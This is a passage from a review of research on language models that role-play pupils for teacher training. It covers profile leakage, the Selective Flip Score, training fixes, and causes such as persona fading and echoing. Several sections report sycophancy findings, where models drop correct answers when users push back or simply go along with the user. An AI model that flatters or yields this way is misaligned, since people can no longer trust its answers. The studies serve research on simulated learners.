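The researchers ran every case three times in each condition with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and two settings of GPT-5.5, one without reasoning and one with high reasoning effort. Four language models judged whether each new reply broke the profile, and people settled the cases on which fewer than three agreed. These are the shares of replies by GPT-5.3-chat that did:

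| | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversation as background | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Conversation replayed | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation regenerated | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Isolated questions produced the fewest violations in four of the five model set-ups. Xu and colleagues call these figures recurrence rates, but they count any violation of the profile. If Raphael showed too much knowledge the first time and too little the second, the second violation still counts as a recurrence.

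The question alone made the model break Raphael's profile in 61.7% of runs, so much of his leakage can't be drift. The model can miss the level in its first reply. *StudentSim* found something similar in chess, where GPT-5.4 had to imitate particular players in single positions. On average it chose the player's actual move 23% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia2, a system trained on human games. These figures don't show whether GPT-5.4 played too well or just differently.

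Caleb's leaks look more accidental. GPT-5.3-chat produced them, but when the conversation was replayed to it under nearly the original conditions, it broke the profile in only 37.3% of runs.

### How much did the conversation add?

The replay test is biased towards finding fewer violations with isolated questions than in conversation, because every case came from a conversation that had led to a leak. Removing the conversation changes the conditions in which the model failed, so one would expect fewer violations even if conversation made no difference in general. A more balanced test would also start from isolated questions that caused leaks and then place them in conversations. Selection can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, since most of the other set-ups showed a similar pattern and their models had not produced the original leaks.

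Some violations can also happen only in a conversation. For example, Raphael isn't supposed to learn regrouping from the teacher, and he can't break this rule without a lesson. A higher violation rate in conversation may be partly due to these extra ways to fail rather than to the persona weakening over time.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. Xu and colleagues don't state how many cases they replayed, but the smallest samples that fit the percentages are 20 cases for subtraction and 17 for science. If those are the actual sample sizes, the difference in subtraction between isolated questions and regenerated conversations is five replies out of 60. The judging adds uncertainty, because a manual review of about 200 replies agreed with the models' majority verdict only 81% of the time.

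GPT-5.3-chat may have broken the profile less often when it wrote its own side of the conversation because the recorded conversations already contained leaks. Raphael's had more than five violations each on average, and a model that continues such a conversation may keep playing the more capable pupil it finds there. If it starts afresh, its own earlier replies may be closer to the profile. Selection could also explain the difference, since the recorded conversations were chosen because they went wrong and the regenerated ones were not. GPT-5's changes to the teacher's lines could also make the last question less likely to cause a leak.

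The results don't distinguish between these explanations. For subtraction, it seems to matter little whether the model takes the earlier replies to be its own, since the rates were almost the same whether the model received the conversation as background or as its own messages. Replaying the conversations with the earlier leaks corrected would show whether those leaks cause later ones.

### Stronger models and more reasoning

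More capable models generally broke the profile less often, but more reasoning did not have the same effect. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on isolated questions but slightly worse in all three conditions with a conversation. This compares only two settings of one model, and the differences are small, so it's safer to conclude that more reasoning didn't help than that it did harm.

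Reasoning before answering helped two of Weatherhead and colleagues' models make human-like errors, perhaps because they were answering isolated test questions rather than conversing with a teacher.

A related problem is that characters use facts they should not know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a fact was hidden from a character, for example because someone said it out of earshot. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, to account for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, the rate at which characters used speech they could not have heard was 72 percentage points above what guessing would explain. Most of these models could nevertheless state correctly what the character had perceived, and letting them think before replying also rarely helped. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked hidden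 facts.

Zhang's characters leak a fact from the prompt, whereas Raphael leaks arithmetic that the model learned in training, so the causes may differ. In both cases, though, a model may be able to describe a character's limits without keeping to them.

### How common is it?

About 15% of the simulated pupils' replies in the 130 conversations broke the assigned profile. This is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, which can't be estimated from this sample because Xu and colleagues included only conversations with at least one violation.

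The closest figure to an ordinary rate comes from ETS's *Driving Innovation for Educator Learning with Generative AI Teaching Simulations*, which tested one conversation from each of 28 educators. They taught Neil, a simulated third-grader who thinks that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction. Raters scored Neil's replies on six criteria and judged 99.6% suitable for his age, but only 93.3% consistent with his assigned knowledge profile.

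A failure rate of 6.7% per reply adds up over a conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 replies would be

1 − 0.933²⁰ ≈ 0.75

or three conversations in four. Failures probably cluster, which would lower this figure. The rate also includes replies that showed too little knowledge, and it may not apply to Raphael, because the educators' task was to help Neil learn, whereas Raphael has to resist learning. ETS was also evaluating its own product.

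### What teachers notice

Teachers have often complained that simulated pupils know too much. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), fifteen trainee teachers practised with Josh, a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Some reported that he was "talking too much" or "being too smart", which made it harder for them to draw out his thinking. Two participants in *TutorUp* (2025), which trains online tutors with simulated pupils who have lost interest, also called the pupils "too smart". When Cao and colleagues tried out revised versions of Josh, three of eight educators noticed a different fault, that he sometimes expressed doubt about answers he already knew.

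The most detailed judgments come from 12 teachers whom Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*. Each teacher had helped a simulated sixth-grader with maths problems, in 35 conversations on average. GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote a wrong solution and then played a pupil who believed it. The teachers found the pupil's language too complex and technical, and said its knowledge sometimes made "huge jumps" where a real pupil's would build up gradually. Some said it gave up its own solution too readily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) measured this tendency in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* by varying the teacher's feedback.

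Even so, teachers had rated 79% of the 2,861 conversations in the full collection as typical of a sixth-grader. Martynova and colleagues compared these with the other 21%:

| | Rated typical | Rated not typical |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's confusion resolved | 83% | 43% |
| Average length in turns | 12 | 16 |

The conversations that seemed odd were mostly those in which the pupil stayed stuck. Of 377 written comments, 51 mentioned repetitive answers. Teachers may therefore have found a pupil more believable when it improved, which makes their ratings a poor way to detect leakage. Raphael, who is supposed to return to the same mistake every time, might have scored badly for keeping to his profile.

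Cecilia has a similar problem. Mikeska and Bhatia report in *Using digital teaching simulations powered by generative artificial intelligence* that ten teachers tried an earlier version of her exercise. Nine found her replies realistic, and eight said the experience was close to real classroom work. But a realistic reply can still break Cecilia's profile. If she knows at once that 6 + 2 is 8, she breaks it, but a real first-grader might know that too, so a teacher who has never seen the profile has no reason to object.

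Teachers can do better when asked to work out a simulated pupil's profile. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a test in which teachers judged simulated pupils' knowledge without being told what it was meant to be. Their median error was 5%. This is good evidence that teachers can recognise a simulated pupil's general level, but an overall judgment can be accurate even if the pupil has solved one problem it should have got wrong.

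### Following a persona through a conversation

Nobody seems to have measured a simulated pupil's knowledge at regular points in a conversation. Xu and colleagues found leaks at various points but did not report whether leaks became more common later. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* measures how close simulated replies are to real students' replies, turn by turn, but a gap between them could be there from the start rather than develop during the conversation.

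*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour at regular intervals. It had five models play students with different levels of symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each student chatted with a friend about school for nine turns. After every third turn, the persona filled in a questionnaire about itself, and other models rated its behaviour since the last check. In open conversation, personas with strong or moderate symptoms kept describing themselves in much the same way, but the symptoms became less visible in what they said.

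Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, extended the test to 28 messages, half of them from the student, with a rating after every four messages. They used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The personas still drifted, and none of the five kinds of reminder tested stopped the drift completely.

Both experiments used language models as raters, and neither measured knowledge. A fall in visible symptoms also doesn't prove that the model was losing the persona. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues replaced the friend with fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the drift shrank by up to 97%. The open conversations may have moved on to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to seem distracted. Regular questions could have the opposite effect with Raphael, since every new subtraction problem is another chance to give the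 right answer.

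## Does a simulated learner change its mind for the right reasons?

If Raphael learns regrouping from the teacher, he breaks his profile, but the same improvement could be a success for a simulated pupil who is allowed to learn. Xu and colleagues leave such pupils to future work.

If a simulated pupil adds fractions correctly after the teacher explains common denominators, it may have learned from the explanation. But if it would have given the same correct answer after any remark, the answer leaked from the model's own knowledge. One conversation can't show which happened, because it includes only one version of the teacher's feedback. An experimenter has to replay the same mistake with different feedback.

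### Three responses to one mistake

Do, Sonkar and Sachan ran this experiment in May 2026 for *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*. In one of their examples, a pupil adds the numerators and denominators of 1/2 + 1/4 separately and gets 2/6 instead of 3/4. The teacher can respond in three ways. The pupil's replies in the table are invented illustrations.

| Feedback | What the teacher says | A believable reply |
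|---|---|---|
| Targeted: addresses the pupil's misconception | The fractions need a common denominator | "Oh, so 1/2 is 2/4, and that makes 3/4." |
| Misaligned: addresses a different misconception | A remark about multiplication | "But I didn't multiply anything. I still get 2/6." |
| Generic: says only that the answer is wrong | "Try again" | "I added the tops and the bottoms. Why isn't it 2/6?" |

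A model that ignores the content of the feedback answers 3/4 all three times. A remark about multiplication doesn't show how to get from 2/6 to 3/4, so the model must have worked out the sum itself.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan took about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. The first, Malrule, contains mostly arithmetic problems whose wrong answers follow from 100 known faulty rules. The second, from the maths platform Eedi, contains multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are labelled with the misconceptions behind them. A language model wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback, in one to three sentences that could not reveal the answer. The misaligned feedback stayed on the same topic, so it sounded plausible. The generic feedback was always the same sentence.

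### The Selective Flip Score

A flip is a change from the assigned wrong answer to the correct one. *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the shares of replies that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The Selective Flip Score compares the first share with the average of the other two:

SFS = *F*_T − ½(*F*_M + *F*_G)

A pupil who always corrects the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise scores 1. A pupil who flips equally often whatever the teacher says scores 0. On the arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B flipped in 91% of cases after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback:

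SFS = 0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10

Even 0.10 makes the model look more selective than it is. The formula can be rearranged as

SFS = (*F*_T − *F*_M) + ½(*F*_M − *F*_G)

The first term, which measures whether the model distinguishes a correct diagnosis from an incorrect one, is only 0.02. The other 0.08 comes from the second term, which measures only how much more often the model flips after a detailed comment than after a vague one.

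Here are the results with the basic prompt:

| Model | *F*_T, arithmetic | *F*_M, arithmetic | *F*_G, arithmetic | SFS, arithmetic | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B, Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B, Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
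| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A second prompt also told the model to think about whether the feedback related to its approach to the problem. Across both prompts, both collections and all seven models, the scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. The second prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's arithmetic score to 0.14, but only because the model flipped less often after generic feedback. Its other two rates stayed the same.

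These rates matter to anyone who uses simulated pupils to judge a tutor. With six of the seven models, a tutor who misdiagnosed every arithmetic mistake would still see about nine in ten pupils correct themselves. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that an AI tutor trained on a simulated pupil can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator.

Perhaps the models gave up the wrong answer so easily because they had never committed to it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan checked this by having each model explain the wrong answer in one sentence before it received the feedback. The scores stayed low. The stronger models' explanations were mostly coherent and fitted the intended misconception, but the models dropped the misconception as soon as the teacher objected. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, often explained the mistake badly and afterwards gave more muddled replies and new wrong answers.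 This check adds only one exchange, so it is weak evidence about a long lesson.

### Giving in, or solving the problem again

Do, Sonkar and Sachan call the fault "sycophantic problem solving". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user even when the user is wrong. Outside role-play, researchers mostly worry about models abandoning correct answers under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this regressive sycophancy, and uses "progressive" for changes from wrong to right. A progressive change is normally welcome, but in a simulated pupil it removes the mistake the teacher was supposed to deal with.

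In some of the flips, the model may simply be giving in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the seven models above, gave up answers it demonstrably knew in 38.6% of cases when the user pushed back without giving a reason.

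But giving in doesn't explain how the models arrive at the correct answer. A model that was only giving in to the teacher could replace 2/6 with any other fraction, but to reach 3/4 it has to do the sum. Most replies that switched to the right answer also gave a plausible explanation, and few switched without any real reasoning.

One of these explanations shows that the correct answer didn't come from the feedback. The problem asked for *x* in |*x* + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The assigned wrong answer was 13, as if the right-hand side were 14. The misaligned feedback warned the pupil not to split up the expression inside the bars. Qwen3-80B (the Thinking version) replied, "I totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative", which the teacher hadn't mentioned, and concluded that there was no solution.

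Other work on challenged answers fits this account. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an empty challenge is useful feedback if the model is allowed to reason before it answers. But *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, empty challenges made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. The two results are compatible if models recover by solving the problem again, since a model can redo a sum but can't work out a fact it never learned. A model playing a pupil can usually do the sum the pupil got wrong, because the mistake was never the model's own.

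Do, Sonkar and Sachan also report that the models that flip most often after generic feedback have the lowest scores. They treat this flip rate, *F*_G, as a sign of problem-solving ability and conclude that better problem-solvers make less faithful pupils. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the formula for the score subtracts *F*_G, so a high flip rate automatically lowers the score. Each model's accuracy without the persona would be a better measure of ability.

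### Training a model to be selective

Do, Sonkar and Sachan then trained two of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models first learned to imitate thousands of example replies written by GPT-4o-mini. In these replies, the pupil corrects the answer after targeted feedback, but keeps it, objects or gets confused after the other two kinds of feedback.

The researchers then tried two ways of improving the result. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one good and one of the model's own bad ones, and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and those that earn more reward than the others become more likely.

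After targeted feedback, a correct answer earns 1 point and any other reply loses 1. After misaligned or generic feedback, a correct answer loses half a point and any other reply earns half a point. The average rewards are therefore

- targeted: *F*_T − (1 − *F*_T) = 2*F*_T − 1
- misaligned: −½*F*_M + ½(1 − *F*_M) = ½ − *F*_M
- generic: −½*F*_G + ½(1 − *F*_G) = ½ − *F*_G

If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the overall average is

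⅓[(2*F*_T − 1) + (½ − *F*_M) + (½ − *F*_G)] = ⅓(2*F*_T − *F*_M − *F*_G) = ⅔ × SFS

The constants cancel, so the reward is proportional to the score. A pupil averages 0 if it always switches to the right answer or never changes its answer. The model can earn a higher reward only by responding differently to the different kinds of feedback.

Imitation alone raised the scores by these amounts, compared with the prompt about relevance:

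| Model | Arithmetic | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

Preference training added little. Reinforcement learning gave the best scores overall, and in three of the four cases it raised *F*_T without raising *F*_M. Models trained on one collection of problems also improved on the other, so they hadn't just memorised those problems.

The gains on arithmetic are more convincing than those on Eedi. A model that learned only to resist the one fixed generic sentence, and still treated the other two kinds of feedback alike, would have an *F*_G of 0 and an *F*_M equal to *F*_T. Its score would then be half of *F*_T, or 0.5 at most. On arithmetic, the two models ended at about 0.57 and 0.59 after imitation, so they must have told correct diagnoses from incorrect ones to some extent. On Eedi they ended at about 0.25 and 0.17, which a model could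 reach without making that distinction. Do, Sonkar and Sachan report that imitation sharply reduced flips after misaligned feedback, but for Llama on Eedi these flips rose along with the desired ones. They suggest that Eedi's misconceptions are so finely divided that a weaker model confuses neighbouring ones.

Language models also wrote the example replies, filtered them and judged the results. The training therefore teaches the researchers' idea of how a pupil should respond, which may differ from how real pupils respond.

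### What the prompt left out

The prompt for the untrained models barely specified the learner by the standards that Yuan and colleagues set for simulators. Each model had to play a student who believed its answer was correct, and to respond as a real student would. The prompt included the problem and the wrong answer, but not the misconception behind it. A model can probably guess the misconception from 2/6, but *x* = 13 is harder to interpret. The teacher's last line, "So what do you think the answer is?", also invites another attempt.

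The missing information probably explains at most part of this. When the stronger models explained their wrong answers, they mostly described the intended misconception and then abandoned it. Raphael's profile states his rule explicitly, and the model playing him still departs from it. A direct test would add the misconception to the prompt and repeat the three kinds of feedback.

Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026), in *AdaTutor*, ran a similar test with a different kind of simulated pupil. A model keeps a separate record of what the pupil knows and misunderstands, and updates it after each message from the tutor, before writing the pupil's reply. In 40 cases, the record changed every time after relevant feedback. It never changed after a request to try again, an irrelevant remark, feedback about another skill or the bare answer. But the instructions for updating the record list nearly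 the same cases and say when to leave it unchanged. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a written rule about learning, but not that it would behave like a learner without one.

The replies were also less consistent than the record. In a separate check, human raters judged 31 instances in which a reply used a skill that the pupil was supposed to lack or misunderstand, and found that only 21 matched the assigned knowledge.

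Ambati and colleagues also tested whether the pupil could use what it had learned. They removed the conversation and gave it new problems that needed the same skill. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 67.7% after relevant feedback. When the tutor had only revealed the answer, the pupil repeated it correctly 82.5% of the time, but its accuracy on new problems stayed at 5.0%. The improvement after feedback is informative because accuracy was low before the lesson. A model like those in the earlier experiment could have solved the new problems from its own knowledge, without learning from the tutor.

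The three-way comparison is also limited by its choice of models. All seven were open-weight models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. If greater ability makes models more likely to solve the problem again, today's strongest models should do even worse. But Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke their profiles less often. Nobody appears to have published the three-way comparison with a current frontier model.

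*StudentSim* provides the nearest figure for a newer model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 out of 1 for switching to the recommended chess move after a coach's advice, while simulators trained on individual players' games scored 0.91. The researchers counted every such switch as a success because they wanted pupils who respond to teaching. They didn't compare good advice with misleading advice, so a model that switched after any remark would also have scored well. A chess program chose the recommended move, and the real player may not have chosen it after the same advice.

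### How real pupils respond

To get a perfect Selective Flip Score, a simulated pupil must always correct its mistake after a short, targeted explanation and never after being told only to "try again". Real pupils are unlikely to behave like this. Some will need more than one explanation, and some will recheck their work and find the mistake themselves.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and Eedi with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15, provides a partial human comparison. Pupils who had answered a multiple-choice question wrongly got help and tried it again. After a written hint about their mistake, 65.4% were right, and after a chat with a human tutor, 91.2% were. Six of the seven models changed their answers to 90% to 98% of Eedi questions after one to three sentences of targeted feedback. The questions and the wording differed, but the models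 seem to learn faster than real pupils even when the feedback is good.

In that trial, a pupil who ruled out their first answer and guessed among the rest would be right 33.3% of the time. If misaligned and generic feedback left pupils guessing, their score would be about 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32. This is only an illustration, because the trial didn't include either kind of feedback. But it suggests that a realistic target may be well below 1, at least for multiple-choice questions, and that training a model toward 1 could make its simulated pupils more stubborn than real ones.

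There is some evidence that feedback about a specific error helps real pupils with the skill involved. Gurung, Baral and colleagues, in *How Common are Common Wrong Answers?* (2023), had teachers write feedback for frequent mistakes in maths homework and assigned it at random. Pupils who received it did better on the next problem if it needed the same skill. The researchers found no significant effect when they counted the next problem regardless of the skill it needed.

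The evidence on generic feedback is more limited. A US government review, WWC's *Providing Feedback on Computer-Based Algebra Homework in Middle-School Classrooms* (2023), covers an experiment in which 33 pupils were told to try again after a wrong answer and 41 received an explanation. On later problems that required applying the method in a new way, the first group averaged 56.8 and the second 64.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected. The explanations also included the correct answer, unlike the targeted feedback given to the models.

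Do, Sonkar and Sachan report no comparison with real pupils' answer changes, and later work doesn't seem to provide one, so the Selective Flip Score of real pupils is still unknown. The closest comparison is in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, which compares simulated and real pupils turn by turn. GPT-4.1, given a simple prompt, matched the correctness of the real pupil's reply 59% of the time. When the pupil made an error, the model made the same one only 2% of the time. But the human tutors were trying to help, so the conversations don't show how pupils respond to deliberately misaligned feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) also uses data from real learners, but it compares ratings of feedback, not answer changes.

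## Why does the assigned level drift upward?

A simulated pupil can exceed its assigned level in its first reply. GPT-5.3-chat often broke Raphael's profile when it received only the teacher's question, and did so more often when it had a conversation to continue. A full explanation has to cover both the high starting rate of these breaks and the increase. Researchers have suggested four causes: the model's knowledge, its training as an assistant, the fading of personas in long conversations, and a tendency to take on the other speaker's role. Several could operate at once, and Xu and colleagues say that their results don't establish a cause.

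### Knowledge the model can't set aside

Yuan and colleagues attribute their competence paradox to "prior-knowledge entanglement". The model can't unlearn the expert's method, so its mistakes tend to be small departures from an expert solution, when they should follow from a beginner's wrong rule.

The training data may also contribute to the upward drift. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares real novices' spoken reasoning with continuations written by models. The continuations were longer, more coherent and more directed towards the solution. One possible reason is that experts wrote most of the worked solutions in the training data, and textbook proofs leave out hesitations and wrong turns. This is a conjecture, since the comparison doesn't vary the training data.

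If knowledge causes the leaks, they should appear even in isolated questions, as Raphael's do, and more capable models should leak more. The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. In the reading tests of *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 raised the simulated pupils' accuracy from 95.8% to 97.4%, and moving from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.7 Flash raised it from 97.2% to 98.5%. Both changes widened the gap with real pupils, who scored 69%. But Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke their profiles less often.

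Differences between the prompts may explain the conflict. The reading prompt asked for a typical 10- to 11-year-old and added that the student "may not always answer correctly", without specifying which questions to miss. Raphael's profile states the exact rule he uses, and a more capable model may be better at following it. If so, more capable models would match the assigned level better when the prompt spells it out, but worse when it doesn't. Nobody seems to have tried both kinds of prompt on the same task.

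Evidence also suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough to cause a leak. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict what a particular learner would do instead of playing that learner. Suppose a car travels 60 km at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h. A pupil who averages the two speeds gets 45 km/h for the round trip, but the car covers 120 km in three hours, so the right answer is 40 km/h. To predict the pupil's answer, the model needs knowledge of both how average speed works and where this pupil goes wrong. *HACHIMI-II* reports that prediction counteracts leakage, so the knowledge that spoils role-play can also be used to predict a learner's errors accurately.

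The training experiment in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* also suggests that a model's knowledge makes a leak possible, but that something else influences whether it happens. Two small models learned to keep a wrong answer after irrelevant feedback but still corrected it after relevant feedback, so the training had not erased their knowledge of arithmetic.

### Training to be helpful and correct

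The most obvious explanation is assistant training, which rewards solving problems. A teacher's question or correction may therefore prompt the model to solve the problem even when it is playing someone who can't. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model faces competing demands in a conversation, because it has to keep the misconception and also respond to the teacher. *StudentSim* combines this idea with the competence paradox and says that habits of reasoning and helpfulness both override the description of the pupil. This account fits well with the finding that models changed their answers after almost any correction.

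To isolate the effect of the training, researchers can compare a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, did this for seven pairs of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each model had to continue as one of the human speakers in conversations from five collections. One of the measures was perplexity, which shows how much a text of *N* words or word pieces surprises a model:

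perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | everything before *w*ᵢ))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely words. For the base models, text by real people had about the same perplexity as their own text. The assistants' own text was very predictable to them, and the human text was much less so. An assistant playing a person therefore seems to produce a narrower range of text than people do. The prompts also differed, since the assistants were told to simulate a user and the base models received only the dialogue.

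*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a similar but small difference in one pair of Qwen models. The base model scored about 0.55 to 0.56 on three measures of distance from real users' behaviour, and the assistant model scored about 0.60 to 0.61.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) tested which kind of model is easier to train as a simulated user. Simulated users trained from base models were better at spreading a request over several turns, ending a conversation and writing like real people. But they were no better at keeping to their role or goal, which is the ability closest to holding an assigned level. Kang and colleagues add that base models may lose track of a person's state of mind over a long conversation. Assistant training seems to make simulated people less natural and less varied, but there is much less evidence that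 it makes them abandon an assignment. None of these three studies gave a persona a child's knowledge.

### Personas that fade

Personas may also weaken over the course of a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tracked them for more than 100 rounds, each a user's message and a reply. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The same models also completed the dialogues without a persona, to show their default behaviour.

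In one type of dialogue, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and put separate test questions after each excerpt. This let them measure the effect of the earlier conversation without the test questions becoming part of it.

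Another language model rated how well the replies matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether they stayed in character. With ordinary requests, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. Even the longest dialogues fitted within the context window of the model playing the character, so the character description was always available to it.

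The replies became more like the model's default rather than more random. The characters' personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a persona. Over the full dialogue, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from default replies fell by 41% (uncertainty range about 37% to 46%). Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

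A simulated child that drifts towards the model's default behaviour would usually move up in level, because the default is to answer correctly. This is an inference, since none of the eight characters had an assigned level of ability. The closest evidence comes from general tasks, such as converting a decimal number to binary. The personas initially did worse on these than the default model, and they did better at every later test point than at the start. But this result depends on an automatic judge that agreed with a human rater on only 58% of 50 sampled comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. A stricter test, with instructions that a program could check, showed no clear rise.

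Fading could help explain why Raphael leaked more during a conversation, since his lessons are long and resemble a series of requests more than an interview about his life. But fading can't explain his leaks on isolated questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the effect of the persona's description, but they did not test this.

### Taking on the other speaker's role

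Liu and Fourtassi's simulated children echoed their caregivers' language more than real children did. In a stronger form of convergence, a model stops playing its own role and starts playing its partner's. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) named this failure "echoing" in *Echoing* and measured it in more than 2,500 conversations between models, mostly playing customers and sellers. A model playing a customer who wants a hotel room might start offering packages as if it worked for the hotel.

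Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and reasoning effort made almost no difference. It began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as conversations went on. Customers echoed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data contain more examples of the business side. If so, echoing may partly be a return to a familiar, assistant-like role.

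*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) gives an example of a simulated client slipping into the adviser's role. The client feels overwhelmed by financial planning and asks for help, but in its next message it asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of the sampled conversations, depending on which two models were paired.

Luo and Laban then changed how each model received the conversation. They kept the words and their order the same but used new labels to mark which lines were the model's own and which were its partner's. The human raters found no echoing after this change. Because the models and personas were the same in both conditions, this is unusually direct evidence of a cause. It suggests that much of the echoing came from confusion about who had said what. Luo and Laban also propose two other possible causes: assistant training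 and a feedback loop in which one lapse makes the next more likely. The experiment doesn't rule these out, since clearer labels might weaken their effects too.

The new labels had a smaller effect on gradual drift. To measure it, the researchers repeatedly asked the client about its worries, feelings and motives, and calculated how far the meaning of its answers had moved from the answers it gave before the conversation:

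drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

The labels reduced this distance by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the models and the question. A persona can therefore keep its role and still change in other ways.

Convergence is a more plausible explanation when a pupil starts using a method that the teacher has just explained than when Raphael correctly says "295 apples". He can't be copying the teacher, who has only asked the question. His replies are also much shorter than the teachers', so he hasn't adopted their way of speaking. And because the teachers were people, two models can't have been amplifying each other's habits.

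A clear difference in status may also help a model stay in a pupil's role. In conversations between simulated doctors and patients, Shekkizhar and colleagues found much less echoing than in sales conversations, and most models showed none. They think the doctor's authority and greater knowledge may keep the roles distinct. Teachers and pupils differ in similar ways, but nobody appears to have run the same test with them.

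### Where the assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant in the internal activity of three open-weight models. They had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 replies for each. They averaged the numbers that a middle layer computed while the model wrote, which gave one vector (a list of numbers) for each role. They then calculated the direction in which these vectors differed most.

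In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end, only 3% of the full range from the edge. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" that runs in nearly the same direction:

**a** = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the other roles

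If **h** is the average activity during a reply, the product **h**·**a** measures how assistant-like the reply is. The researchers could also steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of **a** as it wrote. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. When Qwen 3 was asked to play an economist, its replies normally named Alibaba as its developer, but after steering they gave São Paulo as its birthplace. A model's tendency to act as the assistant can therefore limit role-play, at least in what a character says about itself, though the test did not measure what the characters could do.

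Models can also drift away from the assistant. Lu and colleagues gave the models no persona and had them talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. Help with coding and writing kept them near the assistant's end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This suggests that the position of a reply depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position.

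The messages that kept the models near the assistant were mostly limited tasks, technical questions and requests for practical instructions. "What is 325 take away 30?" is also a limited task, so each problem a teacher sets might move Raphael towards the assistant, while a question about his feelings might not. This is again an inference, because the conversations began with the default assistant rather than a child. The axis also doesn't measure ability or age. Its far end includes hermits and prophets, so a model can move away from the assistant without becoming more childlike.

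### How the explanations compare

The table separates what researchers have measured from the step that would connect it to simulated children and pupils.

| Explanation | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
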